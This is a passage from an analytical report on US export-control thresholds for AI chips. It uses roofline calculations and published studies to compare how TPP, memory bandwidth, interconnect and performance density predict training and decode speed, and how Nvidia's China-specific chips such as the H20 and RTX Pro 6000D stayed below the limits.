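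The new measure would settle some of the arguments over conventions. A zero whose position is known in advance carries no information, so a chip would get no credit for skipping it, and BIS would not need a special rule for sparse matrices. Analogue chips with noisy results would get a lower rating, because random errors reduce the information that gets through. In 2022 BIS simply multiplied the speed of analogue units by 8. The measure also corrects for number formats that waste some of their bit patterns, but this correction is usually small. Hawkins and Vuduc calculate that the standard 16-bit format uses 97.85 per cent of its capacity.

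It would not help with a CPU's clock speed, a die's area, a link that firmware can unlock, or a gaming card's purpose. Hawkins and Vuduc also limit their main analysis to digital chips that always give the same output for the same input, and leave extensions to later work.

Exporters would also have to agree on what counts as a single operation. AI chips multiply blocks of numbers at once. Multiplying two four-by-four blocks takes 64 multiply-accumulates, which count for 2,048 bits if each is a separate operation. The blocks contain only 32 numbers of 16 bits, or 512 bits, but the chip uses each number four times. If the whole block multiplication counts as one operation, the A100's rating falls from 4,992 to 1,248. Hawkins and Vuduc add capacities only for independent channels, and multiplications that share inputs are not independent. A regulator who adopted their measure would therefore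 have to specify the block size, or exporters could get very different ratings for the same chip.

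## Which parameter predicts training and inference performance?

A parameter that every exporter calculates the same way is still a poor basis for a rule if it doesn't track how fast chips train and run models. Engineers often estimate that speed with the *roofline model*, which caps a chip's performance at the smaller of its peak compute throughput and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the program's arithmetic intensity.

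On a graph with arithmetic intensity along the bottom, the attainable speed climbs in a straight slope and then levels off, a bit like a roof. On the slope the processor is waiting for memory, so faster memory speeds the program up and extra arithmetic units don't. On the flat part it is the other way round. The crossover is the chip's peak divided by its memory bandwidth. For the Nvidia H200, with 16-bit numbers, that is:

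989.5 trillion operations per second ÷ 4,800 GB/s ≈ 206 operations per byte

### Where training, prefill and decode fall

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tokens by matrices of weights. For n tokens and a square matrix with d rows and columns, this takes 2 × n × d² operations. At 16 bits, the chip moves 2 × d² bytes of weights and 4 × n × d bytes of inputs and results. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives:

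arithmetic intensity = (n × d) ÷ (d + 2n)

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a width d of 12,288. Prefill with a prompt of 2,048 tokens has an arithmetic intensity of 1,536, far above the H200's crossover of 206. Training is also above the crossover, because the chips apply each weight to thousands of tokens at a time. Decode for one user has an intensity of about 1. An operator would have to serve about 213 users at once to reach the crossover, and more in practice because of the key-value caches.

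Compute throughput should therefore predict training and prefill performance, and memory bandwidth should predict decode performance. But some steps in every layer, such as rescaling the numbers between multiplications, do little arithmetic per byte, so memory bandwidth limits them even in training and prefill.

### Seventy gigabytes per token

In decode, each token takes at least as long as the chip needs to read the weights once. A model with 35 billion 16-bit weights takes up 70 GB, so an H100, which reads memory at 3,350 GB per second, needs at least 20.9 milliseconds per token. The table gives the same calculation for four chips, assuming a single user with a short conversation.

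| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Crossover (operations per byte) | Shortest time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 153 | 34.3 ms |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 295 | 20.9 ms |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 | 17.5 ms |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 206 | 14.6 ms |

TPP gives a badly wrong ranking here. The H20 has the lowest TPP of the four chips but is the second fastest. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 is 43 per cent faster.

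*MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling machine-learning hardware, gives a similar result for a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Ten per cent more memory bandwidth cut the modelled time per token by 8.8 per cent, close to the 9.1 per cent expected if reading memory took all the time. Ten per cent more peak compute did not change it. The relation also holds outside data centres. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) estimates that a 38 GB model would generate about 90 tokens per second on an H100 and 10 or 11 on Apple's M4 Max, a personal-computer processor with 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The ratio between the two speeds is about the same as the ratio between the chips' memory bandwidths.

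The H20 is faster than the H100 only for some jobs. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, prefill with the 70 GB model takes about 143 trillion operations. At peak speed, an H100 performs these in 0.14 seconds and an H20 in 0.97 seconds. The H20 generates each token of the answer 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it finishes sooner only if the answer is longer than about 240 tokens.

The H20's advantage also depends on the number of users. The H20 reaches its crossover at about 37 users, and beyond that each additional user lengthens every step. At about 44 users its steps take as long as those of the H100, which still has unused computing capacity. At 100 users they take more than twice as long as the H100's. These figures leave out the key-value caches, which would let the H20 keep its lead for somewhat more users. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* limits the claim of a 20 per cent advantage to small groups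 of users. It also reports 25 per cent less time between tokens on the H20 than on the H100, but the difference in bandwidth would explain a reduction of only about 16 per cent.

### The H100 and H200 as a natural experiment

The H100 and H200 share a logic die, so if one is faster at a task, the reason is almost certainly the memory. The roofline model predicts no difference in speed for work above 295 operations per byte, and that the H200 will be up to 43 per cent faster for work below 206.

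*LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study from Princeton University, suggests how much of such a gain is achieved in practice. It modelled GPT-3 on four A100s processing eight prompts of 2,048 tokens together, and varied the memory bandwidth while keeping the arithmetic units fixed. Raising bandwidth from 800 to 2,000 GB/s made decode 1.88 times as fast, and raising it again to 3,200 GB/s added another 26 per cent. Prefill gained 14.3 and 3.5 per cent from the same two steps. The second step increased bandwidth by 60 per cent but produced less than half of the decode speed-up that the roofline model allows. Each decode step includes small operations whose fixed start-up time doesn't shrink when memory gets faster. The H200's advantage for a single user is therefore probably real but smaller than 43 per cent.

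Published speeds for the H200 and its successor, the B200, also track memory bandwidth more closely than TPP. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) lists 230 tokens per second per user on the H200 and 353 on the B200, a ratio of 1.53. The B200 has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth of the H200 and about 2.3 times the TPP.

But the H200 also has more memory than the H100, 141 GB compared with 80 GB, and for an operator with many customers this can matter more than the bandwidth. Suppose each user of the 70 GB model has a long conversation whose key-value cache takes up 10 GB. An H100 has room for one such user, and each step reads 80 GB, which gives about 42 tokens per second. An H200 has room for seven users. Each step takes longer because it reads 140 GB, but it produces seven tokens, or about 240 per second in total. The H200 therefore produces almost six times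 as many tokens per second with 1.43 times the bandwidth. This is an extreme case, because the weights nearly fill the H100. If the operator splits the model across two chips of the same kind, the H200 produces about 1.9 times as many tokens per second per chip as the H100.

A large model also needs fewer chips when each chip has more memory. Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, estimate that the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 405 GB in an 8-bit format. Holding them takes at least six H100s or three H200s. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, complain that every mainstream GPU has enormous arithmetic throughput but too little memory to hold a modern model.

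Zhang and colleagues tested how far memory capacity can make up for memory bandwidth. They designed a chip with ordinary DRAM in place of high-bandwidth memory, which halved the bandwidth to 1,000 GB/s but raised the capacity, which no US threshold limits, from 80 to 512 GB. They also doubled the arithmetic throughput to serve the larger groups of users that the extra memory could hold. In simulation, the chip produced 42 per cent more tokens per second in total than the full version of the A100's die. Memory bandwidth is thus a good predictor of how quickly one user gets an answer, but a less reliable predictor of how many users a chip can serve.

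### What slower links cost

The effect of interconnect bandwidth takes more working out, because it depends on how developers divide the model. Take one layer of GPT-3's width, 2,048 tokens, and eight chips that split every matrix between them (tensor parallelism). The chips combine their partial results twice per layer in prefill:

time per layer = (operations per chip ÷ achieved operations per second) + 2 × (bytes each chip sends ÷ one-way link speed)

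The layer has 12 × 12,288² weights, or 1.81 billion. Multiplying 2,048 tokens by these weights and comparing every token with every other takes 7.63 trillion operations, or 0.95 trillion on each of eight chips. At half the A100's peak speed, this would take 6.11 milliseconds.

The partial results for all tokens come to 2,048 × 12,288 numbers of 16 bits, or 50.3 MB. In a *ring all-reduce*, a common method in which the chips pass pieces of the data around a circle, each of the eight chips sends 1.75 times that amount. LLMCompass adds 16 bytes of overhead for every 256 bytes of data, which brings the total to 93.6 MB per chip. An A100 can send 300 GB/s in each direction and an A800 200 GB/s, so the two exchanges together take 0.62 milliseconds on A100s and 0.94 on A800s. The whole layer takes 6.74 milliseconds on the A100s and 7.05 on the A800s, which is 4.6 per cent longer.

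This calculation assumes that the chips stop computing during each exchange, the links run at full speed, and starting an exchange takes no time. Each later row of the table changes one thing from the first row.

| Case | Faster links | Slower links | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800, half of peak compute | 6.74 ms | 7.05 ms | 4.6% |
| The same at full peak compute | 3.68 ms | 3.99 ms | 8.5% |
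| Layer of width 4,096 | 0.92 ms | 1.03 ms | 11% |
| H100 and H800 | 2.34 ms | 2.86 ms | 22% |
| A100 with links cut to 100 GB/s | 6.74 ms | 9.86 ms | 46% |

The penalty grows when the chip computes faster, because exchanging data then takes up a larger share of the time. The faster H800 has the same 400 GB/s links as the A800, but its penalty is almost five times as large. The penalty also grows when layers are narrower, because halving the width halves the data to exchange but cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter.

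In training, the penalty for the A800 falls to about 3 per cent, because the backward pass triples the total arithmetic but only doubles the exchanges. Programmers can hide some of the delay by letting the chips compute while they exchange data, as DeepSeek's engineers did. At least for the A800, these figures fit BIS's 2023 judgement that chips with reduced links were nearly comparable for training. They also support the argument that the threshold was too high, because the loss is substantial at a sixth of the A100's link speed (last row).

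Link bandwidth has almost no effect on decode in this example. For one user, each chip sends about 46 kilobytes per exchange, so the cut from 600 to 400 GB/s adds less than a fifth of a microsecond per layer. Reading the chip's share of the layer's weights takes 222 microseconds. The *latency* of the links, the delay before any data arrives, can slow decode noticeably. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds to complete, the two exchanges add 9 per cent to the layer's time, whatever the bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth, the parameter BIS used in 2022, doesn't measure this delay.

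### Nvidia's limit study of decoding

Latency is also central to a study by Nvidia's own researchers. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how fast decode could run on present and future chips if software wasted no time. Their model extends the roofline with a third term:

time per token = the larger of (compute time) and (memory time) + exposed delay

The exposed delay is the time chips spend waiting for each other. The study's baseline chip resembles Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Memory bandwidth therefore limits its speed on workloads that perform fewer than about 560 operations per byte. With 32 users at once, the researchers found that Llama 3 with 405 billion weights performed 41.56 operations per byte and DeepSeek-V3 performed 89.83, both far below that threshold.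 For small numbers of users, the chips used at most 1 per cent of their peak tensor throughput, which is mostly what TPP counts.

Adding chips increases total memory bandwidth, but with diminishing gains in speed. Eight baseline chips run the Llama model at 86 tokens per second for one user with a context of about 4,000 tokens. With 128 chips, sixteen times as many, the speed rises only ninefold, to 776 tokens per second. For 128 chips, the study assumes three exchanges between chips per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds. Over the model's 126 layers, these exchanges take about 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds spent on each token. Davies and colleagues conclude that the delay per exchange has to be around 1 microsecond, or much of the benefit of faster memory is lost.

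They also found a few compute-bound cases. DeepSeek-V3, when serving many users with short conversations, was limited by compute on all three designs that used DRAM. A cap on TPP would slow such a service, even during decode.

This limit study deliberately leaves out software overhead and assumes that chips fetch data from memory almost perfectly. Real systems are slower, by differing factors, so the results are better evidence about which resource runs out first than about the speed of any particular product.

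### Searching for the fastest chip that complies

The calculations so far compare existing chips or vary one property at a time, but a designer working under an export rule can change every property at once. Ning and Wentzlaff searched for the best designs within limits on TPP, performance density and device bandwidth, and compared them with a restricted chip. Both had worked the year before on LLMCompass, a program that can evaluate the designs in such a search. A user specifies a chip's number of cores, the size of its matrix units and on-chip buffers, its memory and its links. The program then finds the fastest way to run each step of a language model on that chip and estimates the running time and die area.

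The gains they found were 4 per cent in prefill and 27 per cent in decode. This fits the roofline model, in which prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic and decode by memory bandwidth, because the rules capped arithmetic but not the memory bandwidth of a finished chip. In the earlier LLMCompass simulations, raising an A100's memory bandwidth from 2,000 to 3,200 GB/s produced a decode gain of 26 per cent, so faster memory alone could explain a gain of this size, although designers have other ways to speed up decode.

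Ning and Wentzlaff also asked how much two chips with the same score can differ in speed. Suppose that chips with equal TPP take between 10 and 52.4 milliseconds per token, a spread of 42.4 milliseconds. If adding a second requirement, such as a range for memory bandwidth, reduced the spread to 1 millisecond, it would be 42.4 times narrower. That factor is the best result in the study, not the typical one. It is still a strong reason to use more than one parameter, because no TPP threshold can separate chips that have the same TPP but very different speeds.

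Ning and Wentzlaff apply the same idea to gaming cards. They would replace the "designed or marketed" test with one based on architectural features, written so that a company could build a chip that suits games but is inherently limited in AI performance. A regulator could then check the hardware and ignore the advertising. The limit would also remain if someone changed the drivers, unlike the software block that Tiny Corp removed from the RTX 4090.

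It may be hard to find a hardware feature that AI needs but games can do without. Smaller on-chip buffers are one candidate. In LLMCompass, enlarging each core's buffer from 64 to 192 kilobytes improved prefill by 18 per cent, so a gaming chip with small buffers would lose some prefill speed. But a buffer sixteen times larger than the smallest improved decode by only 0.5 per cent. Smaller matrix units would also slow prefill much more than decode. A rule meant to slow decode would have to limit memory bandwidth, which fast games also need.

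Simulations like these are limited evidence for a rule. In tests on Nvidia, Google and AMD chips, LLMCompass's estimates differed from real hardware by an average of 0.7 per cent for prefill and 7.5 per cent for decode, but it assumes a constant clock speed, memory that always delivers its full bandwidth, and the best possible software. A compliant design that exists only on paper also hasn't been tested for manufacturing yield, price or demand. Ning and Wentzlaff's performance results concern inference, so they are weak evidence of how well the combined metrics would predict training, where thousands of chips have to work together.

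### Peak and achieved compute

Even in training, the share of peak compute that chips achieve varies considerably. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with 40,960 processors and no GPUs, sustained 1.54 billion billion 16-bit operations per second while training a model for Earth observation. According to Tom's Hardware, that was about 15 per cent of its peak. A cluster of H200s with the same total TPP, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would train about 2.7 times as fast. Because TPP measures peak compute, it would overstate LineShine's training performance much more than the H200 cluster's.

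Software can change a chip's speed by more than the difference between an H100 and an H200. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) records how engineers tuned the Chinese model MiniMax M3 for AMD's MI355X after the model's release. With 32 simultaneous requests on the same four chips, output rose from 109 to 342 tokens per second per chip. With 128 requests and a 4-bit number format, it rose from 212 to 944, partly because the engineers split the model over two chips instead of four. None of the control parameters changed, but a regulator who had measured the chip's speed before the tuning would have underestimated it by a factor of three or four.

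Performance can diverge even further from the specifications when complete systems are compared. Under conditions that suit the newer system, SemiAnalysis measured up to 55 times the H100's inference performance on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, although each of its GPUs has only about two and a half times the H100's TPP and memory bandwidth. Much of the additional gain probably comes from the fast links, which join 72 GPUs into one group, while the H100 system usually joins eight. The four numbers for a single chip don't include the size of this group, because it is a property of the system.

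This is also why benchmarks can't simply replace specifications. In *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared AMD and NVIDIA chips over six months and found that the results differed by task. A rule based on measured speed would have to fix the model, software, number of users and conversation length, and a different choice could reverse the chips' ranking.

### What performance density predicts

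Performance density is a fair guide to how much compute-bound work a manufacturer can get from a given area of silicon, but a misleading one for decode. Zhang and colleagues simulated a version of the A100's full die with a quarter of the arithmetic units. The smaller die had 57.8 per cent of the original's area and 43 per cent of its performance density. Prefill took 3.25 times as long, so prefill speed per square millimetre fell to 53 per cent of the original's, roughly in line with the density. Decode was only 0.1 per cent slower, so decode speed per square millimetre rose by 73 per cent.

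Designers can thus make better use of silicon for decode by removing arithmetic units, which lowers performance density. The commercial H20, for example, has about 15 per cent of the H100's performance density but decodes faster for a single user. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) warns that for decode "high FLOPS on a giant die does not necessarily mean high performance", where FLOPS means operations per second. It recommends more memory bandwidth and capacity, and better links.

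Density is least informative when chips have very different designs. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI processors, including one from the American company Groq that keeps all its data in fast memory on the die. That memory takes up area without adding arithmetic, so the Groq chip performs 11% as many operations per square millimetre as the H100. Yet *From LLM to Silicon* lists a published speed of 594 tokens per second for Groq's system serving one user of Llama 3.1, more than twice the H200's 230.

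Groq needs many chips to reach this speed. Golden and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion weights needs between 2 and 576 processors, depending on the product. Groq is among the best of the eight for decode if the calculation ignores communication delays between chips, but it loses that position once they are included.

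## How much performance can designers keep below a threshold?

When a designer changes a chip to get it under a threshold, the chip usually becomes less useful. The size of that loss shows how well the threshold resists workarounds. For a given task:

cost of a workaround = 1 − (speed of the compliant chip ÷ speed of the unrestricted chip)

If the compliant chip runs at 90 per cent of the original's speed, the performance loss from the workaround is 10 per cent. A negative loss means the compliant chip is faster. The loss depends on the task, so the same change can slow training substantially without slowing decode. The measure also leaves out chip prices, which matter to buyers who can make up for slow chips by buying more of them.

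How close a chip is to the threshold is a poor guide to how much performance its designers kept. Nvidia has built chips just below several US limits, and some of them lost far more performance than others.

### Training on slower links

Nvidia cut the link speed of the A800 and H800 without reducing their AI arithmetic performance. For eight chips that use tensor parallelism and stop computing during each exchange, the calculation that gave a 22 per cent longer prefill on the H800 gives a training slowdown of about 14 per cent on the H800 and 3 per cent on the A800. Developers can avoid much of this slowdown by dividing the work differently, as DeepSeek did for V3.

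DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each machine. Inside a machine, NVLink carried about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice. Between machines, each chip had its own 50 GB/s network card. DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, so the main traffic came from sending tokens to experts spread over eight machines. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this traffic took about as long as the computation, so chips that computed and communicated in turn would have spent about half their time waiting.

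DeepSeek reduced the traffic by changing how the model chooses experts. Each token goes to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. If those eight were all on different machines, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek's router picks experts on at most four machines. The token crosses the network once per machine, and NVLink then passes it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic to them.

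DeepSeek's engineers hid most of the remaining traffic behind computation. Their scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches into the pipeline of chips from both ends, so that a chip can compute on one batch while it exchanges data for another. The technical report describes the traffic between experts and between pipeline stages as fully hidden. DualPipe requires the chips to store two copies of the model's parameters, but this takes little extra memory when the experts are spread over many chips.

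DeepSeek still had to use part of each H800 to move data. It reserved 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to forward tokens between the network and NVLink and to add up the experts' results. The matrix hardware in those units sat idle, so the model lost the use of about 15 per cent of the chip's arithmetic units.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that, with all this in place, each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.7 per cent of its 16-bit peak. This share overstates how fully the chips were used, because most of the matrix multiplication used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Chips also sat idle for about 2 seconds of every 20-second training step while they waited for work from other pipeline stages. At the reported rate of 273 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days.

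Some of these losses would have occurred without the export rule. The slowest link was the network between machines, which Nvidia had not slowed for China. A developer with H100s and the same network cards would also have had to limit that traffic, overlap it with computation and probably reserve some processing units. The reduced NVLink had capacity to spare. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts per machine in the time the network took to deliver it, but the model used eight experts on four machines, or two per machine. Neither paper reports the same run on H100s, so the performance lost to the slower links is unknown, but the 15 per cent figure overstates it if an H100 cluster would have needed similar reservations.

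The workaround also took engineering time. DeepSeek's programmers wrote custom low-level instructions to keep communication from interfering with computation. But they had to do this only once, and DeepSeek then publicly released its communication library. Other developers with H800s could get much of the benefit with far less work.

### The H20 and its large die

BIS's October 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800, but Nvidia had samples of a replacement just over three weeks later. Patel, Nishball and Xie had thought the rule closed every loophole. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), they described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and performance density.

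The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Both give a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the first branch of 3A090.b begins. To escape the second branch as well, a chip just below 2,400 TPP needs a density under 3.2, and so a die larger than:

2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres

The H20 uses the same die as the H100. The H100's TPP of 15,832 and density of 19.45 imply an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. Wccftech reports the same figure.

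The density limit alone would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600 on this die, so the TPP limit of 2,400 constrained Nvidia. Going past it would have been very expensive, because a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more must have a density below 1.6 to avoid the rule, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia would have needed two dies nearly as large as the H100's to gain a little more TPP.

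At the H100's performance density, the H20's arithmetic units would fit on about 122 square millimetres. The rule required Nvidia to use more than six times that area. A designer can fill the extra space with circuits that TPP doesn't count, such as on-chip memory, or switch off some of the arithmetic units on an existing large die. Extra memory may speed up some programs, but a new layout takes time and money to design. Switching units off doesn't require a new die, which helps explain how Nvidia had samples so soon.

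A die as large as the H20's takes up a sizeable part of a wafer. A wafer would hold only about 66 dies of that size, compared with several hundred of 122 square millimetres.

The switched-off units may have cost Nvidia less than their area suggests. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that manufacturers build spare units into large dies so they can disable defective ones. The full H100 die has 18,432 general-purpose cores, but products based on it use only 16,896 or 14,592. A die with too many defects for an H100 might still work as an H20, although Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many H20s it made this way.

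Nvidia also charged less for the H20, which partly compensated buyers for the lost performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. By those figures, the H200 offers about twice as much TPP per dollar as the H20, though it has 6.7 times the TPP.

The 2023 rule did not limit a finished chip's memory or link bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 96 GB of memory running at about 4,000 GB/s and left NVLink at the full 900 GB/s. With so little arithmetic throughput, the H20 was much more useful for decode, which depends on fast memory, than for training. Ning and Wentzlaff's simulated designs gained much more in decode than in prefill, which suggests that other designers would make the same choice.

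The H20 performs 85 per cent worse than the H100 on work limited by arithmetic, but 19 per cent better on decode with a single user, because it has faster memory.

IFP's estimates for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large show how much the H20's reduced arithmetic performance slows training. The model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A cluster of just under 2,700 H20s, about the number that would reach BIS's supercomputer threshold, would have needed four to nine months, depending on how much of their peak performance the chips achieved. The same number of H100s at the same share of peak performance would have needed roughly 18 to 41 days.

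### Graphics memory in place of HBM

The government's letters of April 2025 limited memory bandwidth, the property that had made the H20 attractive. A month later, techpartner.news' *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China* reported Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia could not modify Hopper, the H20's generation, any further under the restrictions. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) reported that Nvidia's next chip for China would use GDDR7, the latest graphics memory, instead of the high-bandwidth memory it had planned.

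That chip was the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia began shipping in September 2025. A Reuters report, in CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), gives its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, just under the limit of 1,400. Nvidia has published no formal specifications, but the figure is easy to check. The datasheet for the unrestricted server card, NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, lists 1,597 GB/s. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese version has 448 data wires to its memory where the unrestricted card has 512. If each wire runs at the same speed:

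1,597 × 448 ÷ 512 ≈ 1,397 GB/s

The card's design is also evidence for the 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel gave its customers. The investment bank Jefferies had earlier estimated a cap of 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s, The Express Tribune reported. If that had been the limit on memory bandwidth alone, Nvidia would not have needed to cut the card's bandwidth so far.

According to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*, the 6000D has 84 GB of memory and 19,968 general-purpose cores, compared with 96 GB and 24,064 cores in the unrestricted workstation card. Its 32-bit arithmetic runs at 97 trillion operations per second, down from 126 trillion. That rate alone gives a TPP of about 3,100, enough to bring a data-centre chip under 3A090.b. The card therefore seems to rely on both its slower memory and the more lenient treatment of products not designed or marketed for data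 centres.

The loss is much greater compared with the H20. Memory bandwidth is 65 per cent lower, so a model with 70 GB of weights needs at least 50 milliseconds per token for a single user instead of 17.5. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* points out that the 6000D also lacks NVLink. If it has the same expansion slot as the unrestricted server card, it can exchange about 128 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s for the H20.

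A model with 140 GB of weights needs two 6000Ds or two H20s, but the H20s can exchange partial results about seven times as fast. The combined limit of 1,700 GB/s left only about 300 GB/s for links, so the 6000D's connection could have been faster but could not have matched the H20's. A UBS analyst quoted by Business Day (2025) expected a chip with conventional memory to be insufficient for some training and inference.

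Large Chinese companies showed little interest in Nvidia's 6000D. CP24 reports that some placed no orders and that the card was slower in tests than the RTX 5090. US rules bar the 5090 from China, but buyers could find it on the grey market for less than half the 6000D's price of about $7,000. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to produce 1.5 million 6000Ds in the second half of 2025.

Weak demand for Nvidia's 6000D is consistent with the chip losing a lot of performance to stay below the threshold, but it doesn't show how much. Chinese companies were also waiting for H20 deliveries and hoping for approval of the B30A, a much faster chip that Nvidia had planned for China. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the 6000D.

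### Parameter, level or logic

The table compares the four chips. The performance losses in training for the A800 and H800 assume tensor parallelism with no overlap between communication and computation, so a developer using DeepSeek's methods could lose less. The decode figures assume a single user.

| Chip | Compared with | What Nvidia cut | Cost in training | Cost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
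| A800 | A100 | Link speed by 33% | 3% | About 0 |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed by 56% | 14% | About 0 |
| H20 | H100 | Arithmetic by 85% | 85% | −19% |
| RTX Pro 6000D | H20 | Memory bandwidth by 65%, and NVLink | Unknown | 65% |

The table has no separate row for performance density because the density limit required Nvidia to use more silicon but did not make the H20 slower. The limit would have affected speed if Nvidia had been unable to make such a large die.

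The rule did not cover the A800 and H800 mainly because it joined its criteria with "and"; "or" would have covered both chips. But the bandwidth threshold was also too high, since links of 400 GB/s were still fast enough for the way DeepSeek trained.

A much lower link limit would have hurt performance even if the rule covered only chips that exceeded both the link and arithmetic limits. Suppose DeepSeek had had no fast links inside its machines. A token going to eight experts could have needed eight trips over the network instead of four. Communication, which had taken about as long as computation, would then have taken about twice as long. Since overlap can hide only as much communication as there is computation, training would also have taken roughly twice as long, a loss of about 50 per cent in training speed. This estimate is rough, because DeepSeek might have designed a different model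 to avoid some of the loss. Still, chip designers would have had to give up a lot of either arithmetic performance or training speed.

DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that, during decode, traffic between experts limits V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user when every chip has a 50 GB/s network card. With links that carry 900 GB/s in each direction, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. So a threshold on interconnect bandwidth can limit a chip's usefulness if the threshold is low enough and the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

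The export controls fell short on the H20 because of the parameters they limited. The limits on TPP and density made the H20 a poor chip for training, which was BIS's stated concern in 2023, but did nothing to slow decode for a single user. A stricter TPP limit would not have helped much. Halving the H20's arithmetic throughput again would have slowed decode only for operators serving more than about 18 users at once.

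The April 2025 limits covered memory bandwidth, the missing parameter, and applied to any chip that met any of three conditions, so a designer could not keep the H20's memory bandwidth by slowing its links. The level of the limit also mattered. To stay below 1,400 GB/s, Nvidia had to accept much slower decode. A chip just below the January 2026 limit of 6,500 GB/s could decode over 60 per cent faster than the H20 and still qualify for case-by-case review, if it met the other conditions.

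### Slower chips in larger numbers

A threshold can be effective even if Nvidia sells a chip just below it. If that chip trains models at 15 per cent of the original's speed, the control has removed most of the performance it was meant to restrict. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the B300 with the best Nvidia chip exportable under each set of rules. The B300's TPP is 3.54 times that of the best chip allowed by the 2022 thresholds and 23.6 times that of the H20, the best allowed by the later ones.

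The usual reply is that buyers can make up for lost performance by adding more chips. If a workaround cuts a chip's speed by 85 per cent, a buyer needs 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 times as many chips, to get the same total speed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that when buyers can connect different chips in similar ways, performance per dollar matters much more than the performance of each chip. IFP estimates that Chinese developers could use H200s to match an American training cluster of B300s for about 50 per cent more, and expects the Chinese government to cover some of the difference.

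The H20's training penalty also looks smaller when measured by price, since enough H20s to match the TPP of one H200 cost only about twice as much as the H200. But training on more chips usually means more traffic between them.

The 6000D is worse value than the H20 for decode. At $7,000, it costs about $5 per GB/s of memory bandwidth, while an H20 at $10,000 to $12,000 costs $2.50 to $3. Matching one H20's memory bandwidth would take almost three 6000Ds and cost roughly twice as much.

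Adding chips works best for decode because chips that each hold a copy of the model can serve different users without exchanging data. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by April 2025 would have provided as much peak arithmetic as about 194,000 H100s, but as much memory bandwidth as about 1.55 million. Extra chips help a single user less because of the delays between chips that Davies and colleagues modelled.

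A buyer also has to be able to get the extra chips. DeepSeek built a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000. Its engineers attribute the gap to "policy and regulatory constraints". Its chief executive has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Manufacturing limits the supply further. An H20 takes as much silicon as an H100, so matching the arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s would take about 6,700 large H20 dies. Nvidia could not have made that many more chips quickly when it was already selling everything it produced. If production catches up with demand, money becomes the main obstacle, unless the government also limits the total, as the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed.

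## Does a parameter keep its meaning as chips and models change?

A threshold that forces designers to give up most of a chip's performance today may force them to give up very little in five years. This can happen in two ways. Chips can get faster while the threshold stays the same, which a regulator can fix by changing the number. Or the parameter's definition can stop tracking capability, so that a chip with a low score still does the work the rule was meant to prevent. Changing the number doesn't help then, because a higher score no longer reliably means a more capable chip.

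Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure from 2006, has become less suitable for AI chips because it ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, as Nvidia gave priority to shorter numbers. In 2025 AMD's best chip had almost 63 times the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best, but only 12 per cent more 16-bit performance. The two chips are nearly equal for AI, but no threshold on 64-bit arithmetic could treat them that way.

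### How fast a fixed level falls behind

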